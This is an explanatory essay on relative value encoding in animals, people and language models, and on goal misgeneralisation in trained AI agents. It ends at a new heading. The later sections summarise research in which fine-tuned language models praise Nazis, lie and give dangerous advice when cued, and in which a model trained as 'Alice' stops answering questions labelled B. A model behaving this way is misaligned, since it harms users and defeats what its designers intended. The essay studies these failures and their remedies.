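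The pattern resembles the HYBRID model, which gives some weight to the wait and some to the comparison. Kacelnik and colleagues argue that the birds accurately remember how long each wait was and that the setting affects only how good they find it. On this view, a starling that picks the wrong key still knows how long the food will take. Similarly, the villager could remember both salaries perfectly and still prefer job X.

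An animal's own condition during learning can have a similar effect. In another experiment, starlings learned about one key while hungry and another after eating. They later preferred the key they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. The preference weakened as the researchers lengthened the wait for that key. Kacelnik and colleagues report consistent results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. This preference would often work well in nature, because food is worth more to an animal when it is starving. In the experiment, however, it persisted even when the hunger that had made the food more valuable was gone.

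### The same test in eleven countries

Most participants in such experiments live in rich Western countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated a test of this kind with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Local researchers ran it in each country's official language.

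Participants learned about four pairs of options. In two pairs, each option gave 10 points or nothing, and in the other two, each gave 1 point or nothing. As before, one option in each pair gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The important choice in the transfer test was between the worse option from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better option from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants chose the option worth 2.5 points only 33% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country.

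Another choice was between the better option from a 10-point pair, worth 7.5 points, and the better option from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. Participants picked the option worth ten times as much only 56% of the time. Both had been the right answer in their own pairs, so someone who remembered only that would have to guess.

People seem to have made the error because they had learned about the options in pairs, not because they disliked the risk of a 25% chance. Anlló and colleagues also gave the same participants the same options as lotteries, with the amounts and probabilities written out. This time about 60% of choices went to the option worth 2.5 points, and about 90% to the option worth 7.5. A general dislike of risk should have affected the written lotteries as well.

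The countries differed clearly in how people chose between the written lotteries, but the researchers did not detect a difference in how strong the bias was after learning. They conclude that the bias is a built-in feature of human thinking. That goes further than the data, since all these countries have schools that rank pupils and jobs that rank workers. But the result makes it unlikely that the bias comes from one culture.

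### What relative encoding is good for

Evolution might favour relative measures partly because feelings have a limited range. These experiments show that relative encoding also has a more immediate benefit, which is to make it easier to choose correctly within each pair.

Suppose someone picks the better of two symbols with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/β))

where d is the difference between their stored values and β sets how random the person's choices are. With β at 0.15, roughly the average that Bavard and colleagues estimated, an ABSOLUTE learner would eventually pick the better symbol of the 1-euro pair 97% of the time. For the 10-cent pair d is only 0.05, so the same learner would be right just 58% of the time. A HYBRID learner with a weight of 0.5 would be right 86% of the time, and a RELATIVE learner would do as well with cents as with euros.

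The participants did only slightly worse in the cent pairs than in the euro pairs, by 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. People with a higher relative weight did better in the 10-cent pairs and worse in the transfer test. Part of this correlation may be built in, because the researchers estimated the weight from the participants' choices.

Relative encoding also helps people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids losing a euro gets nothing, which isn't rewarding in itself. But if "nothing" counts as a success because the alternative was a loss, they can learn from it. Participants in the 2018 experiments learned about losses and gains equally well.

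The ABSOLUTE model fitted the first half of each session better and the RELATIVE model fitted the second half better, so people moved towards relative values as they learned. The relative weight was also higher among people who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs and could say how many pairs there were. The bias therefore doesn't seem to be a sign of poor attention. During the learning sessions, people never had to compare symbols from different pairs, so those who worked out how the task was organised could safely ignore such comparisons until the surprise test required them.

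### Is it the reward for reaching a goal?

Comparing outcomes is only one possible explanation for these choices. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available. Their model calculates reward as

ω × (1 if the option was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × (outcome)

where ω is the weight on reaching the goal. In the 2018 task this is mathematically the same as the HYBRID model, so the preference for the 7.5-cent symbol can't tell us which explanation is right.

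Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the two would differ. Fifty people learned about two groups of three options. In each group, a low option gave about 14 points, a middle option about 50 and a high option about 86. Sometimes people chose among all three options in a group, and sometimes between only two. When there were only two, the middle option often appeared with the low option in the first group and with the high option in the second.

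If people rescale outcomes by the range of the whole group, both middle options should get the same value: (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. But the first group's middle option was the best available in 20 of its 40 appearances, while the second group's was never the best in its 40 appearances because the high option was always there too. If we count 100 points as 1 and set ω to 0.5, the first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

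In the transfer test, participants chose the first group's middle option over the second group's 76% of the time. They estimated its average reward at about 56 points, and the other's at 39. The result was the same in a second sample of 55 people.

This counts against the idea that people rescale by the range of the whole group, but not against relative encoding in general, because people may have treated each pair as a separate context. In that case the first middle option was at the top of its range in half its appearances, and the two models would make the same predictions. Molinaro and Collins tried to prevent this in a control experiment by leaving the unavailable option and its outcome on the screen, and they got the same pattern. But participants could still have paid attention only to the options they could choose.

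Molinaro and Collins fitted both models to older experiments, with mixed results. The goal model best described more people than range adaptation did in a data set of 800 participants (34% against 19%) and in Gold's data (50% against 39%). Range adaptation did slightly better in the data from 2018 (52% against 45%).

### Or is it habit?

An even simpler possibility is that people choose out of habit. While learning, they choose the better option in each pair more and more often, and they may keep choosing it when it is later paired with a different option.

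Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, proposed a model that learns absolute values in the ordinary way but also gives each option a repetition score. After every choice, the chosen option's score moves a little towards 1 and the rejected option's score moves a little towards 0. In the long run, an option's score is close to the proportion of times the person chose it over its partner. In a new choice, the model adds each option's score to its learned value.

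This could explain why participants preferred an option that was rewarded 60% of the time to one that was rewarded 80% of the time. The 60% option had been paired with a very poor option, so suppose people learned to choose it 95% of the time. The 80% option had been paired with one that was nearly as good, so suppose they chose it only 60% of the time. Adding the reward rate and the choice rate gives 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55 for the first option and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 for the second. The model therefore picks the option that is rewarded less often, without ever comparing one outcome with another.

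Habit could also explain the experiment with the middle options. People will have chosen the first group's middle option often, because it was frequently paired with only the low option. They will rarely have chosen the other group's middle option, because the high option was always available. So the result distinguishes the goal model from range adaptation but not from habit.

Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalysed six older data sets with 350 people, including some of Klein's and Bavard's. In one new task, they showed one pair 50 times and the other 30 times to vary repetition more directly. People were more likely to choose options they had repeated more often, and they also valued these options more highly. Across the data sets, Wagner and colleagues' model fitted better than range adaptation, learning of differences and the goal model.

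Klein and colleagues checked their own data for an effect of repetition. People who had chosen an option more often while learning were not clearly more likely to choose it on the first new trial. But with only 30 people in one experiment and 24 in the other, they could have missed a modest effect.

Habit explains the starlings' preferences less well. The birds encountered one key at a time, so they could not have got used to choosing C over D, yet they still preferred C to B. However, starlings and people may reach similar preferences in different ways.

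The explanations make different predictions about the villager who now works from home. If habit is responsible, the villager should favour job X only if it repeatedly chose to stay in that job, for instance by turning down other offers. A villager assigned to X by lottery would have no such habit but would still remember being ahead of its colleagues. Researchers could run the same test on people by having a computer make all the choices during learning while participants see the outcomes of both options. If participants still preferred options that had been paired with worse ones, habit could not be the whole explanation.

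### Language models that learn from a list

Language models allow an unusual version of this test, because a researcher can put everything the model needs to know in its prompt. The studies described here used models from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how current models choose.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between slot machines and win as much money as possible. The four pairs of machines had average payouts of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36, and individual payouts stayed within a few dollars of these averages. Each pair appeared five times. After each choice, the researchers added both machines' payouts to a list in the prompt. After these 20 rounds, the model chose between machines in all 28 possible pairs, with the full list still in the prompt. The researchers repeated the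 procedure 30 times for each model.

Two of the four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B, learned the original pairs well. The table shows how often these two picked the higher-paying machine when it had been the worse of its original pair and the other machine had been the better of its own. The gap was 3 dollars in three of these choices (21 against 18, for example) and 15 dollars in one (33 against 18).

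| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 gap | GPT-4 Turbo, $15 gap | Llama-2-70B, $3 gap | Llama-2-70B, $15 gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list of payouts | 13–17% | 90% | 47–53% | 87% |
| Request to rate feelings about each machine | 20–30% | 100% | 57–63% | 100% |
| Explicit comparisons | 3% | 63% | 10–17% | 20% |
| Request to estimate expected winnings | 80–100% | 100% | 80–93% | 97% |
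| Each payout on its own line | 80–87% | 100% | 43–53% | 87% |

With a plain list, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose wrongly when the gap was small and correctly when it was large. Llama-2-70B did no better than chance when the gap was small.

The explicit comparisons added no new facts. The plain list gave the payouts of two machines, and the new version also stated that one had paid, for example, 4 dollars more than the other. This addition made GPT-4 Turbo wrong almost every time when the gap was small. Llama-2-70B chose the machine that paid 18 dollars over the one that paid 33 in 24 of 30 runs.

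Asking the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing nearly eliminated the bias. William Hayes and Douglas Wedell had given people a similar instruction, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4 Turbo's bias also decreased when each payout was on a separate line, so that the list no longer showed which machines had appeared together.

These results narrow down the possible causes, at least for language models. Forgetting can't be responsible, because the prompt included all the payouts. Habit can't be responsible either, because each prompt was a fresh start and the list did not include the model's own earlier choices. Hayes and colleagues also rule out a reward for reaching a goal, on the grounds that language models have no goals of their own. This argument is weaker, because the prompt gave the models a goal, and a model could treat "best of the pair" as a mark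 of success without having any other goals.

A second study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), tested four models on five tasks, including a version of the euros-and-cents task. On average, adding explicit comparisons to the prompt raised the share of correct choices in the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. Relative encoding has similar benefits and drawbacks for people.

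The bias was less general than the first study might suggest. The researchers worked out how often a perfect player would pick the machine that had done better in its original pair, since that is sometimes the right choice. The models exceeded this rate in only two of the five tasks when given a plain list, but in four when given explicit comparisons. In a version of the euros-and-cents task, a perfect player would pick that machine 62.5% of the time. The models picked it 64% of the time with a plain list and 78% of the time with comparisons.

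Hayes and colleagues also fitted a learning model much like HYBRID to these choices. The average weight on relative outcomes was 0.13 with a plain list and 0.26 with explicit comparisons. We can't compare these weights with the 0.26 threshold for the 7.5-cent symbol, because the researchers rescaled the absolute outcomes before combining them with the relative ones.

It isn't clear where the models got this bias. They might have picked it up from text by people who compare things in the same way, or it might result from how the models process a list. It does not seem to depend on the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, a Google model without such training, on the slot machines from their first study. It picked the machine with the better history 61% of the time with a plain list and 91% with comparisons. A perfect player would have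 picked that machine 62.5% of the time.

They also examined the activity of 3,072 units in Gemma-7B's last hidden layer just before it chose. With a plain list, 19% of the units tracked the difference in what the two machines paid, and 3% tracked the difference in how they had compared with their old partners. With explicit comparisons, 2% tracked the first difference and 72% tracked the second. Both prompts included the payouts, but the wording largely determined whether the last layer represented them.

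The standard prompts in both studies told the models to choose without explaining why. Estimating expected winnings almost removed the bias, and a model that works through the payouts before it answers is doing something closer to that. So a newer model that reasons at length might do well on this test, even if it would still show the bias when it had to answer at once.

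## When do trained AI agents pursue the wrong goal in a new environment?

In transfer tests, people and starlings pursued the right goal, money or food, but misjudged which option gave more of it. An AI agent can instead become skilled at pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers have deliberately produced this failure in small simulated worlds, where they control everything an agent encounters in training and can then change one thing at a time.

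### Two definitions

The two definitions that later researchers usually start from both date from 2022. Langosco and colleagues judge an agent by its path through the new environment, meaning the states it visits and the actions it takes. If the agent is pursuing some reward R, the probability of its path is

p_agent = Σ p(path | R) × p(R)

The sum runs over every reward the agent might be pursuing, and p(R) is how likely each one seemed before anyone saw the path. If the agent is only running a fixed routine d, the probability is

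p_device = Σ p(path | d) × p(d)

The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is greater than p_device on average across its paths.

The researchers checked this on a small grid, where an agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the same square. They then considered how it might behave after a change. If it kept walking to the old square when the goal moved, the probability that it was pursuing some reward was 0.9999. If it had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. All the possible rewards are easy to list on a grid because each one is a square, but the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

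The definition also leaves the researcher to judge what counts as "little of the intended reward", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. For example, the villager can buy half as much in job X as in job Y, and the researcher has to decide whether half counts as little.

Shah and colleagues define the failure without probabilities. They call a behaviour consistent with a goal if, with no further training, it amounts to doing that task well. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in the new environment,

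- it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

This definition adds the first condition to the one from Langosco and colleagues. It is also broader, because it applies to any system that learns, with or without reinforcement learning. One example is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Researchers gave it ten worked examples of a dialogue in which it asked a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they then asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked the user what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

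Neither definition requires an agent to have a goal written down somewhere inside it. Both describe what it does.

### How often does the coin have to move?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, where it had to dodge enemies and obstacles and earned 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and getting to the far right required the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The agent ignored the coin once it was moved.

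When the coin was in a random place, the agent sometimes hit it on the way to the end of the level, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin less often, which suggests that it had learned something about coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that the agent missed visible and invisible coins almost equally often.

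Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so more often reduced it further. In the repeat experiment, the researchers made an even milder change, varying the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins wherever they were.

A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. The agent learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

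The CoinRun agent learned two different proxies. It consisted of an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated the value of each state and so helped to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to states near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times that the agent reached it, although the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

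### Why agents learn the proxy

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that doesn't always match reward in training, because it loses little reward if the proxy seldom fails. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in episodes of 25 steps. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Monsters were almost always around in training, so collecting shields was usually sensible. The agent ate some apples and was never rewarded for a shield, so in principle it could have learned that apples earned reward and shields didn't. But in episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples as a result. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't do this.

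In this case, the agent itself changed the environment by destroying the monsters. The same researchers trained another agent to chop trees that grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

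More frequent feedback may explain why another agent learned to collect keys as a proxy for reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded it for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

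An agent's network may also learn some visual features more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the way this agent learned.

An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves that are useless elsewhere. Training on more varied levels can teach it robust skills without teaching it the right goal. The CoinRun levels varied in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to run and jump in any level. But the coin was always in the same place, so the agent learned to run to that place rather than to the coin.

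### Predicting goals from training

Each of these experiments shows that an agent can learn a proxy, but doesn't tell us how to predict which proxy another agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict agents' goals from their training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained hundreds of agents in mazes, gave each agent a different training history, and then tested the agents' preferences.

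Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls. An agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible goal objects were a cross, a diamond, a plus and a ring, each in black, red or blue. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million.

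The main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve had one stage of training, each with a different one of the twelve objects. The other 96 started as copies of these twelve and had a second stage with one of the eight red or black objects. Brown and Young trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that did not affect the reward, in at least some of their mazes, bringing the total to 298.

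For the test, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, bringing the total to 24 objects. They placed each of the 276 possible pairs in mazes and let every agent try each pair 100 times. Any one object appears in only 23 pairs, so most of the choices were between objects that the agent had never been trained to reach.

Nothing in training required an agent to have orderly preferences between such objects. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score. The probability that an agent chooses A over B is then

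1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An agent's scores, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, on average across all 298 agents. This figure excludes pairs in which the agent had no clear preference. Guessing would have been right half the time.

An agent whose choices follow one score per object can't have a preference cycle, except by chance. So the agents mostly had consistent preferences, like the villager who ranks jobs by relative income. The remaining 10% could include some real cycles, but the scores could also have been wrong by chance, since they came from only 100 attempts.

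An agent can have coherent preferences without having misgeneralised its goal. If an agent trained to reach a red cross has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, neither choice is a mistake, because its training reward did not cover either object. An agent's choice is clearly wrong by the standard of its latest training if the goal of that training is in the maze and the agent goes to something else.

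### Salient features, lasting goals and blocked ones

When choosing between new objects, the agents gave more weight to some features of their original goals than to others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Crosses affected preferences most and the colour black least, probably because the maze walls were also black. Overall, shape mattered more than colour to these agents, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem went by colour. Both teams used the same training algorithm on images, so we can't assume that a feature that is salient in one environment will be salient in another.

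Agents trained in two stages often kept their goals from the first stage after the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither had earned it any reward for the last 3 million steps. Brown and Young found the same pattern across all the two-stage agents in the main analysis.

An earlier goal could also prevent an agent from learning a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on red crosses. It already went for red things, so it could find the crosses without learning about their shape. Its preference for red became stronger instead. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a sound later presented with the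 light.

The order of training mattered when the two goals had a feature in common. Agents often had a much weaker preference for crosses when they were trained on the cross second. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers found no strong effect of order.

### Training as a series of projections

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. The agents' networks have 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but the model describes each agent with only ten, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how training would change those numbers.

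Write an object as a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Let w be the agent's ten numbers, and let S be a table of saliences that is the same for all agents. The value of an object to the agent is

V = φ · Sw

If S is nonzero only on its diagonal, this is a weighted sum. We multiply the salience of each feature the object has by the agent's number for that feature, then add the results. Nonzero entries off the diagonal represent confusion between features, as when training an agent on one shape also makes it like another shape.

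An agent that can reach the goal object or do nothing reaches it with probability

p = e^V / (1 + e^V)

The model assumes that training increases

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the agent's success. The second is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, so it stops p from reaching 1. A larger τ makes the agent pursue its goal less reliably.

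To see how training changes w, we multiply together three rates of change:

1. J changes with p at a rate of 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p). Since (1 − p)/p = e^−V, this equals 1 − τV.
2. p changes with V at a rate of p(1 − p).
3. V changes with w at a rate of Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped.

So each step of training changes w in proportion to

(1 − τV) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The first two factors are ordinary numbers, so w always moves along the direction Sᵀφ. It stops when 1 − τV is zero, which is when the value of the goal object reaches 1/τ. If the object was worth V₀ at the start of the stage, the agent ends up with

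w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The values of w that make the goal object worth exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. Training moves w to the nearest point on this hyperplane. A second stage of training does the same with a different hyperplane, starting from where the first stage ended. Old goals last because each stage changes the agent only as much as it must to make the new goal valuable enough.

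### Own income and relative income, trained in turn

Suppose an agent's jobs can have either or both of two features, high own income and high relative income. Own income has a salience of 1, relative income has a salience of 2, τ is 0.5, and both of the agent's numbers start at zero. Training continues until the goal job has a value of 2.

First we train the agent in a village, where the goal is a job with high relative income. For this goal, Sᵀφ is (0, 2), so the agent's numbers change from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Relative income now has a value of 2 × 1 = 2, and own income has a value of 0.

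Then we train the agent in a city, where the goal is a job with high own income. Now Sᵀφ is (1, 0), and the numbers change from (0, 1) to (2, 1). Both features have a value of 2. The agent has learned to like money, but the value of relative income hasn't changed because it played no part in the training.

The table shows the results of this and other training histories. The last column gives the chance that the agent picks a job with only high own income over one with only high relative income, assuming it takes one of them.

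| Training history | Value of own income | Value of relative income | Chance of picking own income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own income only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Relative income only | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Relative income, then own income | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Jobs with both | 0.4 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Relative income, then jobs with both | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Own income, then jobs with both | 2 | 0 | 88% |

When the goal job has both features from the start, relative income gets four times as much of the job's value as the other feature. Relative income is twice as salient, which doubles both how fast the agent's number for it grows and how much that number adds to the job's value.

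Blocking occurs when jobs with both features come in the second stage of training. An agent from the village already gives such a job a value of 2, so the second stage changes nothing and the agent never learns to value its own income. The agent would look perfectly trained to anyone watching that stage.

In the maze experiments, blocking was only partial because every goal had two features. Suppose all saliences are 1. Training on red diamonds gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross then starts with a value of 1, from red, and further training adds another 1, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 1.5 and cross gets only 0.5, half of what it would get in a new agent.

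The model can also show how training might remove an old value. Suppose we train the village agent to choose high own income, but place a job with high relative income next to each goal job as a distractor. The agent can then earn more reward by liking the distractor less. In the solution to the model's equations, the value of own income rises to about 2.2, the value of relative income falls from 2 to about −1.6, and the agent picks own income 98% of the time. So in this model, the agent stops valuing relative income only if it has to choose between the two kinds of income, and earning a lot in a city isn't enough.

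### How far the model can be trusted

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, the salience table and two others, to the whole set of agents. They measured the error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prediction | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
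| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Earlier training matters, since leaving it out makes the predictions much worse. But ignoring the order of the training stages hardly changes their accuracy. The order effects are real, but either they account for little of the variation between agents or the model doesn't capture them well.

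As a stricter test, the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a prediction of equal chances.

All the agents had the same training algorithm and the same type of network and maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they don't know how much an agent's preferences would change with a different random start. No agent had more than two stages of training. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. The income example shows what the model implies, but it isn't evidence that people or other AI systems learn this way.

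### Do language models misgeneralise their goals?

Companies train language models in several stages, so the effects of an earlier stage might persist in these models too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues gave a language model further training to write code with security flaws when users asked for programming help. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

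Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether harmless training data would prevent this. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. Afterwards, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It also behaved normally when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they were bored on a fishing trip.

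They also mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told the model to format its answers as Python code, 25.0% were misaligned, and 22.3% still were when only 20% of the data was flawed code. Training the model on flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully remove the behaviour. The cue from the first stage could still bring it out, much as the maze agents still preferred blue diamonds, but nobody has shown that the two effects have the same cause.

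These results fit the definitions of goal misgeneralisation poorly. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that received correct feedback in training, whereas here the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples. It is also hard to name a goal that fits the behaviour. Praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice are both harmful, but a goal of causing harm would not easily explain why three-quarters of the answers were not misaligned, even with the Python cue. Like the CoinRun agent, the models behaved well in most situations, and someone had to change the right detail to find the problem.

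Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a closer example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in two ways. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. At first, the model replied as Alice or Bob about equally often, and got 40% right under each label.

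The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its score rose to 63% on questions labelled A and fell to zero on those labelled B. This meets all the conditions set by Shah and colleagues, because the feedback was correct, the model could still have answered the questions labelled B, and it consistently replied as Alice instead. But the researchers had built in the failure, so the experiment can't show how often it happens by itself.

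Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of policies. Policy i has a share qᵢ of the replies and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, and a number ηᵢ determines each policy's share, with qᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ, then training changes ηᵢ at the rate

qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Training increases the share of policies that earn more reward than average, regardless of what they would do in other environments. If two policies earn the same reward, the one that starts with the larger share gains share faster as long as there are worse policies to replace.

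Suppose a program contains two villagers. One pursues relative income everywhere, and the other pursues it in the village but would switch to purchasing power in a city. They earn the same in the village, so training there can't favour the second villager for being more flexible. If the program contains only these two, their shares don't change. If it also contains worse policies, training will replace them, and whichever villager started with the larger share will increase its lead.

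Regular retraining might not solve this. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose policies depended on the year attached to a task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. After it was then trained on tasks from 2026, it still underperformed on tasks from 2027.

### Choosing training environments that prevent the failure

The obvious remedy is to train agents in situations where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal, for example by moving the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked how many such situations an agent needs in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal.

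Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues only the proxy does as well as possible in the other 99%, so ignoring the intended goal lowers its average reward by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, and if it stops at one whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best, that agent may be pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward.

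One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, which is the most reward any agent could get in a level minus what this agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the adversary keeps giving it such levels until it goes for the cheese.

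In theory this always works. Some agent does as well as possible in every level, so it has no regret. If training gets within 0.02 of that, the trained agent's regret is at most 0.02 even in the adversary's worst level, so its average regret is also at most 0.02 in any mixture of levels, including those it meets after training.

The researchers compared the two approaches in three simulated mazes. When they drew levels at random in fixed proportions, agents learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough. When an adversary chose the levels in the maze with cheese in the corner, 1% was enough for every version of the method, and some versions needed less.

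The method can fail if the adversary never finds a distinguishing level. An adversary that could edit levels sometimes created one, but only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The method can also fail because regret is hard to measure. Usually nobody knows the highest possible reward in a level, so the program uses the highest reward its agent has achieved there so far. In the maze with keys and chests, this estimate was so misleading that the most flexible adversary produced worse results than random levels did.

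For the villager, the method would mean including city jobs in its training. Taking job X over job Y in the city has a regret of 50,000 a year in purchasing power, so an adversary would repeatedly offer the villager that choice. But someone would first have to think of including cities and reward the villager for what it can buy there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels and that the agent can train in them. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every kind of variety that will matter, since countless things stay the same throughout training. Their example is an assistant that learns before a pandemic to book its user's meetings in restaurants.

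They also suggest training several models that all do well in training but might behave differently elsewhere, and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could reveal an ambiguity nobody had thought of. But if all the models had to agree, a person might be needed too often for the system to be useful.

More data doesn't help unless it breaks the link between the proxy and the reward. In the recipe experiment, four-fifths of the data was harmless, but every fish recipe was poisonous and no other recipe was. The harmless recipes made it easier for the model to tell when to behave badly. Harmless fish recipes would have tested the link, as coins in the middle of a level did.

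## What goes wrong when a machine learns its reward from human choices?

In the maze experiments, researchers wrote the reward and knew it was right. Nobody can write a formula for a good career or a helpful answer, so designers often have a program infer the reward from people's choices. The program can mistake a means for an end, as the grain-loving villager's assistant did, so the reward can be wrong before anyone trains an agent on it.

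Suppose the large employers in a town jointly run its best school, and each gives its share of places to the children of its highest-paid staff. A mother there chooses job X, where she earns more than her colleagues, over job Y, which pays twice as much. Her AI assistant sees this choice and many like it, and could infer either that she values rank itself or that she wants rank in order to get her child into the school, much as the women in Cole and colleagues' model compete to get richer partners.

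Both explanations predict the same choices until she moves to a town where the schools admit every child. An assistant that inferred that she wants rank will then keep recommending job X, while one that inferred that she wants good schools will recommend job Y.

### Learning from pairs of clips

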